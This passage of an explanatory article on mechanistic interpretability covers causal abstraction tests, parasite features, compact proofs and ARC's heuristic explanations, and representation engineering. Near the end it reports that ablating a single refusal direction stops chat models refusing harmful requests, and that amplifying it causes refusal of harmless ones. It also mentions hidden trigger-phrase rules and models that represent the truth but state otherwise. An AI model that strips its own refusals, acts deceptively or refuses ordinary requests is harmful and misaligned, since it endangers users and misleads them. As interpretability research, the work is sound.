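- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption that layers lose no information almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but they think it mostly holds in practice.

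The example of adding three numbers shows roughly why the theorem is true. Because the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover $a$ and $b$ from them, add the two, and label the result $S$, whether or not the network ever adds $a$ and $b$. A swap then combines $S$ from one input with the leftovers from another. This combination usually corresponds to no real input, so whoever builds the map can turn it into activations that make the network output 12. The network then passes the test even though the map did the adding.

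Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice by training reversible neural networks to serve as the maps. One of their tasks was to complete sentences about two people. After a text introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer map, the IIA was 100 percent at every size, even when the networks had random weights. As with the dead salmon in the brain scanner, the result was spurious, since networks with random weights have not learned the algorithm.

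A more complicated map can also make an apparent finding disappear. On the puzzle about pairs of objects, rotations fit well in early layers and badly in the third, which seems to show where the network performs the computation. With the more complicated maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even on an untrained network.

The one exception was the algorithm that just stores the first object, which stayed at about 50 percent with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so a search can still fail to find it.

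*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, then claims that an object runs a particular program become trivial. A popular answer was to require that the mapping also respect cause and effect. The theorem is a stronger version of the problem because its mappings already meet this requirement.

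### Allowing only simple maps

An obvious response is to go back to rotations, or to linear maps more generally. A linear map can only stretch, turn and mix activations, so it can't look up answers in a table. In the Pythia experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect fit only once the 410-million-parameter network had finished training, and its accuracy roughly followed the network's progress on the task. We would expect this if the map reflects what the network has learned.

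But justifying a restriction to linear maps requires a claim about how networks store information. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large language model in which a causal variable was found to be non-linear. They also describe a counterexample in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction, so one line held several values. Someone who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the networks kept no separate record of the positions. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable, but admit they can't justify the intuition formally.

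*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed how linear maps can be misleading too. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, $g$ and $n$. The number $g$ is −3 if a sentence's subject is masculine and +3 if it is feminine, and no later part of the network uses it to choose verbs. The number $n$ controls the verb, which is plural if $n$ is positive. "The man" gives $g = -3$ and $n = -1$, and "the woman" gives $g = 3$ and $n = -1$, so both correctly get a singular verb.

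Now suppose we test the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs by aligning its variable with the sum $g + n$, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. If we put the woman's 2 into the man's sentence and leave the difference $g - n$ at −2, converting back gives $g = 0$ and $n = 2$, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives $n = -4$ and a singular verb. Both swaps match the hypothesis, although gender does not affect this network's verbs. The alignment combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated one that controls the output, and Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

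They found this parasite in a version of Pythia with about a billion parameters, using a rotation plus a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. It wouldn't mislead anyone, since the unaltered network still writes "the woman is", but their other case might. Meta's Llama 3.1 gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right, and a natural hypothesis is that it carries the one as people do. If so, copying the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a state, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

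When the researchers deleted the state's two dimensions, the network's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about the same as when they deleted two random dimensions. The state was enough to control the answer, but accuracy barely depended on it. Other components may have taken over its job, so the deletion result isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also link the same carry signal to changes other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had found the network's carrying mechanism.

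Restricting the map is still worthwhile because it blocks the trick used in the theorem. But even then, a high IIA isn't enough to show that the simple model describes the network's computation, and running the deletion test as well takes little effort.

### Counting the map as part of the explanation

If a map can do the computing, it seems only fair to count its length. The description length of the explanation would then be

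$$L(\text{high-level model}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{residual})$$

This fits the approach of Gauderis and colleagues, who recommend fixing the largest error the user will accept and then looking for the least complex explanation within that limit. Their approach handles the extreme case of a map with an entry for every combination of inputs. Such a map is about as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it doesn't simplify anything.

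Less extreme cases are harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure the map's complexity. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a rotation to locate two yes-or-no variables in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The high-level model fits on one line, but the rotation contains 16.8 million numbers. Much of the rotation is irrelevant because each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions, but listing those directions still takes roughly a million numbers per variable. Counting all these numbers makes the explanation look terrible, while ignoring them all brings back the problem raised by the theorem.

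Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the property on its own, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the field never settled how powerful a probe should be. Without a principled way to penalize a map's complexity, it is probably best to report the IIA for several maps of increasing complexity, and to do the same for an untrained network. In the Pythia experiment, maps of one or two layers eventually fit perfectly as training went on, while the random network needed a much more complicated map, and this difference gives us some information about the trained network.

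However, measuring the map's length won't detect parasites. The map in the example with the man and the woman consists of one addition and one subtraction, which is as short as a map can reasonably be.

### Does it hold in new cases?

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. Under its assumptions, a network implements every algorithm for its task, because for each algorithm there is some set of interventions that controls the network in the way the algorithm specifies. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory. People usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already recorded, and a good one should help them predict what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training.

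Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the results, the ability should carry over from smiling faces to arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. An alignment between a simple model and a network should likewise carry over to new cases. A contrived alignment probably won't, because it depends on details of the cases used to build it.

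Sutter, Minder and colleagues give evidence for this in their own paper. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the IIA was low. The perfect score on random networks therefore depended on testing the map with names used in training.

The study of Alpaca is a better test, because it includes an alignment that ought to survive. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, which it did correctly 85 percent of the time. They wrote down four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

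| High-level model | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Checks whether the price is above the lower limit, then does the rest | 0.90 |
| Checks the lower and upper limits separately, then combines the results | 0.86 |
| Stores the two limits as one interval | 0.72 |
| Measures the distance from the midpoint | 0.70 |

Random rotations score about 0.5 for the models that check limits and about 0.6 for the others, so the gap is wider than it looks. Wu and colleagues then fitted an alignment using only the limits 5.49 and 8.49, and tested it on 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the original limits and 0.95 on the new ones. An alignment for both limits still reached 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

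They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The best alignment scored 69 percent, hardly better than the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer. Its score fell to zero on all the new conditions. So in this case, testing on new kinds of input clearly distinguished a trained network from an untrained one.

A map could pass this test for the wrong reasons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also got their 100 percent scores on random networks using sentences held back from training, but those sentences contained the same names as the training sentences. The new cases therefore have to be of a new kind, and there is no rule for how different they must be. Parasites are a further difficulty. If a network represents gender along the same direction in all sorts of sentences, and another direction always controls the verb, a false alignment between the two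 should carry over to new kinds of sentences.

A true account can also fail the test. A network might check both limits when the prices are in dollars and do something else when they are in lira. The account of the dollar cases would be correct but would fail to generalise to lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard could say that it explains a narrower ability, which seems right, but then we can't tell from a failure to generalise whether an account is false or just narrow.

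Still, this is the most convincing reply, because it gives people a reason to care which alignment they have. It also requires more than causal abstraction alone can provide. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that predicting behaviour in new settings requires knowing something about how the system works and learns. A short account can predict such behaviour correctly, but researchers have to choose the new cases well, and knowing the mechanism helps them do so.

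### When several explanations pass

Even with sensible maps, a network may have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of many ways to do this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

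Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for circuits that compute XOR by themselves and then labelling the neurons. This gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible with each other, meaning that they set out to explain the same behaviour in the same way but named different algorithms or put the algorithm in different places.

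As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are far fewer chances to find that a neuron's label is wrong than in a language model that handles millions of different sentences. But Méloux and colleagues are right that somebody has to show that the problem goes away with size, and there are reasons for doubt. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and researchers have also found two different algorithms for modular addition.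 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that a network and a high-level model can have more than one alignment.

Whether this plurality is a defect depends on what people want to claim. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists don't consider this a problem. Likewise, if two alignments both have a perfect IIA, then both sets of swaps have the effects that their high-level models predict. The plurality is therefore harmless for somebody who wants to control the network, since either alignment will work, at least for the kinds of input the test covered.

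The possibility that different high-level models pass the same test matters when somebody claims that the network works in one way and not another. Suppose an auditor finds a model of a lending network that has no variable for race and passes every swap. If a rival model that includes race also passes, the auditor's result doesn't show that the network ignores race. Passing the test supports the claim that the model's variables can control the output. To claim that the network uses no others, the auditor also has to look for rival models and rule them out.

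## Judging an explanation by the proof it shortens

Swapping activations tests a simplified account on only a sample of cases, so the parts of the network it leaves out might still matter in an untested case. Because a mathematical proof covers every case, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using proofs to grade explanations. Running a small network on every possible input and counting the right answers proves how accurate it is. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to skip most of that work and still prove that it is accurate.

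The aim of each proof is to establish a number $b$ for which

$$\Pr_x\bigl(\text{the network is right on } x\bigr) \ge b$$

The proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights and a written argument that the result is a valid lower bound for any weights. Checking the proof mostly means running the program, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A short proof means the explanation compresses a lot. If $b$ is close to the true accuracy, the explanation is also faithful. Both properties are necessary, because proving that a network is right at least 0 percent of the time takes no computation.

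In an ordinary experiment, researchers set the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to their average and see whether the network still works. In a proof, they must assume that those parts take the most harmful values possible. This is a much stricter test, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use it to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of its source.

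### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of them from different random seeds to see whether proofs designed around one network would work for the others. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

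They began by analyzing the parts of one network. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the attention it gives the number one below, so 50 gets 3.4 times the attention of 49 and vastly more than 20. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The short account is therefore that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 10,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

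The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. That takes about a minute, but longer inputs soon make it impossible. For a network that reads 20 numbers, it would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Knowing a little about the mechanism makes the proof much shorter. Take the input 20, 7, 50, 33. The right answer is 50, and 33 has a special role because the network gives its answer at the last position. The other two numbers, 20 and 7, could still pull the network toward a wrong answer. But attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 20s and 7s can't pull this kind of network further off than the worse of the two would by itself. The proof therefore only has to check simpler inputs that contain 50, 33 and copies of just one other number, such as 20, 20, 50, 33 and 7, 7, 50, 33. If the network is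 right on all of these, it must be right on the original.

The proof now only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ of these, with a few variations of each, no matter how many numbers the network reads. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that it needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and the proof treats everything else as error.

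Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, the attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head might attend to. The rows are almost identical, so a single list of 64 rising scores can nearly replace the whole table. In total, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of shorter ones. These are four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

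| Proof | What it uses about the mechanism | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network attends to one number, and order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also rises with the size of the number, whatever the last number is | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Quadratic in the attention part | A single list of scores replaces the table, and nobody calculates the table to check | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

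The last proof takes about as many operations as the one above it because these networks are so small. Its advantage would appear only with a larger network.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It also scales to longer inputs. For networks that take 20 numbers as input, it proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes. Further down the table, the proofs get shorter but prove much less. A perfect explanation would give a proof that was both short and tight, so the drop suggests that "look at the largest number and copy it" isn't quite what the network does. More direct evidence is that, among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a single list.

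The grade also depends on how carefully the proof is constructed. A careless proof may assume that an input number is 50 when bounding one part of the network and 12 when bounding another. Avoiding most of this inconsistency raised the accuracy proved by the sub-cubic strategy from 35 to 70 percent, with no change in the proof's length and no new insight into the network. A loose bound may therefore be due to a flaw in the proof rather than in the explanation.

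Gross and colleagues also report that shorter proofs use more understanding, which they measure by how few numbers a proof has to fill in by calculation. Brute force has to fill in $2^{30}$, one for each of the 64 output scores on every input, while the cubic proof fills in $2^{14}$. But filling in numbers takes operations, which add to a proof's length, so the measures of length and understanding were bound to agree to some extent. The comparison between networks at a fixed proof length is better evidence.

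### Why the baseline is every run and not the weights

The cubic proof goes through some 262,000 combinations to explain why a network gives the right answer on 17 million inputs. Without an explanation, the only answer available is the record of all 17 million runs, so the proof should be compared with that record, and it is much shorter. It would count as a failure if it were compared with the size of the network, which has only 8,320 weights.

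Gross told Filan that this changes what counts as compression. A sparse autoencoder makes the network bigger, but it may still shorten the record of the runs because few of its features are active on each input.

Measuring a proof by the work of checking it also keeps a short training script from counting as a good explanation just because it exactly describes a network's weights. The script proves nothing about accuracy until someone runs it and tests the resulting network on every input. However, the measure doesn't include the time people spend finding a proof, even if they study the network for months, or account for whether anybody can read the result. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

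### Structureless noise

The leftover part of the attention table is tiny. The main pattern, the single list, has a strength (a singular value) of about 7,800, and the next strongest has about 13. Standard interpretability tests would suggest that the leftovers do nothing, but proving this with little computation is difficult.

The table is the product of four smaller tables of weights, each with a main pattern and leftovers. The leftovers look random, and Gross and colleagues call them structureless noise. Multiplying the four tables mostly cancels the leftovers, but a proof that avoids the multiplication has to allow for them reinforcing one another. The most direct way of doing this gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so it proved nothing useful about accuracy.

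A simple calculation shows why this gets worse with size. Suppose that all we know about 10,000 errors is that each is 0.01 in size. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100. If the signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. With $n$ errors, the worst case is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical case. A network adds up thousands of numbers in this way at every layer, and the gaps multiply, so after $L$ layers

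$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{typical case}} \approx n^{L/2}$$

With three layers of 10,000 neurons, the proof would have to allow for errors a million times larger than the ones that occur. Real networks are more complicated, but the trend is the same.

For the network that finds the largest number, the longer proofs take the obvious approach of multiplying the tables and inspecting the result. Gross explained to Filan that this stops working for most networks because they have neurons between the tables, and each neuron may be on or off depending on the input. A proof then has to consider every combination of on and off neurons, which is about as much work as running the network on every input.

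Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Gross said in 2025 that he had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and that he was advising projects to retrain networks to remove the noise. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must cover every way the parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour. The Center's position seems stronger for networks as they are. Retraining might get around the problem, but the proof would then be about a different network, which is less useful to someone who wants to understand the original than to a developer who plans to release the retrained version.

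### The clock and the pizza

The network that learned modular addition is a harder case, because it has a layer of neurons that researchers had described only from the outside. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, summarise the earlier work. Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that the network places each number on a dial,

$$a \mapsto (\cos ka,\ \sin ka)$$

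where $k$ sets how fast the dial turns. It then combines the two positions by multiplication, as in the school formula

$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos ka \cos kb - \sin ka \sin kb$$

and gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right one.

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420, which is the same position as 60, where 2 is. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbour 3 scores almost as high, at 0.87. On a second dial that turns five times as fast, 2 scores 1 again and 3 scores −0.87, so their totals are 2 and 0. The trained networks mostly use three to five dials.

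Ziqian Zhong and others named this algorithm the "clock" and found that some networks use another, which they called the "pizza". A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two positions instead of multiplying. For 9 and 5, that point lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and the network doubles this angle to get 420 degrees again, which gives the answer 2. Doubling also fixes a problem with pairs such as 11 and 1, whose angles average 180 degrees although the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 0 degrees. Both angles, when doubled, give the same position on the dial.

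The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the dial, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. The scores reflect this:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor doesn't depend on $c$, so both algorithms give the same answer, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. But the factor makes that answer's lead over the others very small when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

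Even with every score available, a network's outputs can point to the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues tested both formulas on a network of the pizza type, which added numbers on a 59-hour clock. The clock formula fitted its scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. They found the reason only when they looked at the neurons.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

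The layer that doubles the angles has 512 neurons. Earlier researchers ran it on all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs of numbers to check that it does so, but this is the brute-force proof again and doesn't explain *how* the layer doubles them.

Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron works mainly with one dial. It responds most strongly when the incoming point lies at a particular angle, and pushes the output towards another angle. The second angle is almost exactly twice the first, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons for one dial is therefore close to calculating an integral:

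$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The network approximates the area under the curve as school textbooks do, by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The angle $\phi$ at which a neuron responds determines where its rectangle's height is measured, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width.

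This account makes it possible to bound the layer's error without trying any inputs. One part of the calculation is easy to handle exactly. With that part separated out, the remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so within a rectangle it can differ from the measured height by at most twice the distance from the point where the height was measured. Adding up these maximum differences over all the rectangles, with an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double, gives a limit that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. The calculation goes through the neurons once, instead of once for each of the 3,481 pairs.

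The proved limit is loose. It is between 48 and 70 percent of the typical signal, depending on the dial, while the actual error is 3 to 5 percent. An error of 50 percent could easily change the answer, so the limit is far from proving that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a hole next to it. They have no quick way to calculate how much cancels. Even so, any limit below 100 percent shows that the integral accounts for some of what the layer does on every input.

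They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input and output dials matched. In those 100 networks, the actual error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the dials.

Finding the short account took a lot of component-by-component inspection. Yip and colleagues needed the main dial, input angle and output angle of each of the 512 neurons, and they started from dials that other researchers had already discovered. But nobody had to interpret each neuron separately. A neuron that responds at 40 degrees and pushes towards 80 looks arbitrary by itself. It makes sense only as part of the whole collection, which covers the circle and is what the explanation describes. A person can understand the integral without knowing any neuron's angles, though checking it by computer requires all of them.

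The inspection also explained the puzzling scores. Most neurons respond weakly to a second dial that turns at twice the speed of their main one. This weak response strengthens the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method fails. The first short account left out this response because it was small, just as Friedman and colleagues discarded the low-variation directions from their bracket-matching networks.

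### Counting surprise instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center helped fund the work on compact proofs, but it wants to replace proof with something less strict. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, yet nearly everyone believes it, because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another. The Center calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. Someone reasoning this way makes a best guess by assuming there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out, and revises the guess if more structure is pointed out later.

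For a network, this means estimating the effect of the noise instead of assuming the worst. The Center wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. The explanation follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

Without proofs, there has to be another way to grade explanations. The Center proposes adding up two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

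$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first amount counts how many things in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. Their sum has the same form as description length, and a lower sum is better.

The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The top and bottom halves of the circuit take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the final output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

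Somebody then notices that the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time if its inputs are random. Noticing this costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and the total falls to

$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25$$

Next, they notice a pattern in the NOT gates of the two halves. At the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT, the other doesn't, and at later layers the two halves match. Accounting for this pattern takes 15 bits for 15 pairs of connections. The pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. The total is now 107.17, so accounting for the pattern has reduced it little, if at all.

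Finally, they notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits. Together with the pattern of NOTs, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR always gives TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits. The circuit was made by copying a random half and negating it, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

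The second step shows that the total is an unreliable measure of progress. The pattern of NOT gates was half of the right answer, but it improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit until somebody found the other half.

Whether the explanation is shorter than a list of outputs also depends on the size of the circuit. For a version with two inputs, the same explanation would take 5 bits, but listing the outputs for all four input combinations takes only 4. With 16 inputs, the list would take 65,536 bits and the explanation only 47, because it covers many cases at once. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, the Center accepts that a lookup table may be the best explanation.

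This approach gives up certainty. If a network has a hidden rule that makes it misbehave on one secret phrase, a heuristic explanation that misses the rule will give a confident but wrong estimate. The Center hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, including rules like this one, and by watching the network during training, when the structure forms.

### How far the two programmes have scaled

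Researchers have also used compact proofs on other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied them to networks that learned generalised forms of addition, which earlier researchers believed they had explained. The new explanation accounted for structure that the earlier ones had missed, and the proofs supported it for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failures helped show where it did not apply.

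Gross also described to Filan an unfinished attempt to build proofs almost automatically from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a network's layers together. Each proof would assume that the crosscoder describes the network perfectly and then bound the error. Bounding the error requires checking how each pair of features interacts, which saves work only if there are far fewer pairs than inputs.

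The Alignment Research Center changed direction in 2025. Its *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as well as somebody could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it happen would take around $10^{18}$ runs on random inputs, but somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

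Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with statistics that describe the inputs as a group, such as averages and correlations, and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than running the network on random inputs did with the same amount of computing. The method did especially well on rare events. With computing equivalent to about 5,700 runs, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30 percent. With eight hidden layers, though, the most detailed version did worse than random runs.

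A network with random weights consists entirely of structureless noise, so this method handles what defeats compact proofs. It can't yet handle the structure that training adds, which is what an explanation of the largest-number network or the pizza network describes. Gross suggested to Filan that the two approaches could be combined, with proofs for the structured parts and heuristic estimates for the rest. That seems sensible, but someone would still have to find the structure.

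Progress on trained networks has been slow. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work at the Alignment Research Center, reports that methods that looked inside language models with one to four layers beat simple random sampling, but not the best methods that treated the network as a black box. The Center's *AlgZoo* offers a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a challenge, because the field is not close to understanding them fully. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the Center's researchers, says the Center has no non-trivial example of finding and using structure that it fully understands. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent.

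Even success might not help people understand networks. *Competing with sampling* predicts that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use it to estimate, for example, how likely the network is to cause a disaster. People would have better reason to trust this estimate than an oracle's track record, because it would come from the network's mechanism. But they still would not be able to explain the network.

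## Explaining whole behaviours without listing the parts

Even the shortest proofs about clock arithmetic began with someone studying the neurons. Some researchers skip that step and try to explain a whole behaviour of a large network, such as why it refuses a request or how it learns from the examples in a prompt. They may look for one pattern across all of a layer's activations, work out what the training task rewards, or treat a chatbot as a character with a personality. None of these accounts lists the network's components, so they are a good test of how much people can understand without such a list.

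### A direction for honesty

The idea of looking for patterns across a whole layer comes from neuroscience. David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two views of how brains produce thought. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, thought results from connections between particular neurons, so neuroscientists should explain it by tracing circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, they should study the joint activity of a population of neurons. They can treat that activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron and describe how the point moves, without assigning a function to any single neuron.

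Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the Hopfieldian view to language models. They see research on circuits as AI's counterpart to the Sherringtonian view, which they argue has explained simple mechanisms but had less success with complex ones. They doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a longer account of a circuit could include the components that take over. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, later made a broader case for top-down research with Laura Hiscott.

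To find a direction for honesty, researchers start with contrasting prompts. They run a chat network on the same statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and record the activations at the same points in the text. Because the statements don't change, subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel most of what has nothing to do with honesty.

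Suppose a layer has only two neurons. For one statement the activations are (4, 3) in the honest run and (1, −1) in the dishonest run, and for another they are (7, 2) and (4, −2). Both differences are (3, 4), which gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ after scaling to length 1. Real differences never agree this neatly, so Zou and colleagues use a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main direction they share. Any new activation $h$ then gets the score

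$$v \cdot h = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2$$

The honest runs score 4.8 and 5.8 and the dishonest ones score −0.2 and 0.8, so an activation of (5, 3), which scores 5.4, looks honest. Researchers can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the network is writing, which is known as steering and should push the text towards honesty. Nobody has to know what either neuron does, and between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

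A good score shows only that the direction correlates with honesty. For stronger evidence, Zou and colleagues recommend pushing the activations along the direction, removing the direction to see whether the ability suffers, and restoring it to see whether the ability returns. Most of their experiments either read a direction or push along it. They also warn that a direction can be good for reading a concept but bad for controlling it.

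Zou and colleagues' best-known test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite popular misconceptions. Researchers normally take the answer the network gives the highest probability, and the largest Llama 2 chat network got 29.9 percent right that way. When Zou and colleagues instead took the answer that scored highest along a direction for truth, it got between 66 and 70 percent right. They conclude that the network represents the truth but often outputs something else, which they call dishonesty. But the usual method favours popular misconceptions because they are probable text, and this can explain much of the gap. Asking the network to rate how true each answer was gave 59 percent.

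### One refusal direction, then several

Refusal became the standard example of a complicated behaviour with a very short explanation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat networks with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction that seemed to control refusal. Removing it stopped the network from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the network refuse harmless ones. For example, one network refused to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

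This was surprising because refusing sensibly seems to take several steps, such as recognising what somebody wants, judging whether it could hurt anyone and choosing a reply. Researchers could apparently control whether the model refused by using a single direction, even though that direction doesn't describe any of those steps.

Within a year the account had become more complicated. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found several directions that control refusal independently. They also found cones of such directions, meaning that a few basic directions can be mixed in any positive proportions and the mixture still controls refusal. Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because later layers can make a change along one affect the other, so the researchers had to test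 independence by intervening.

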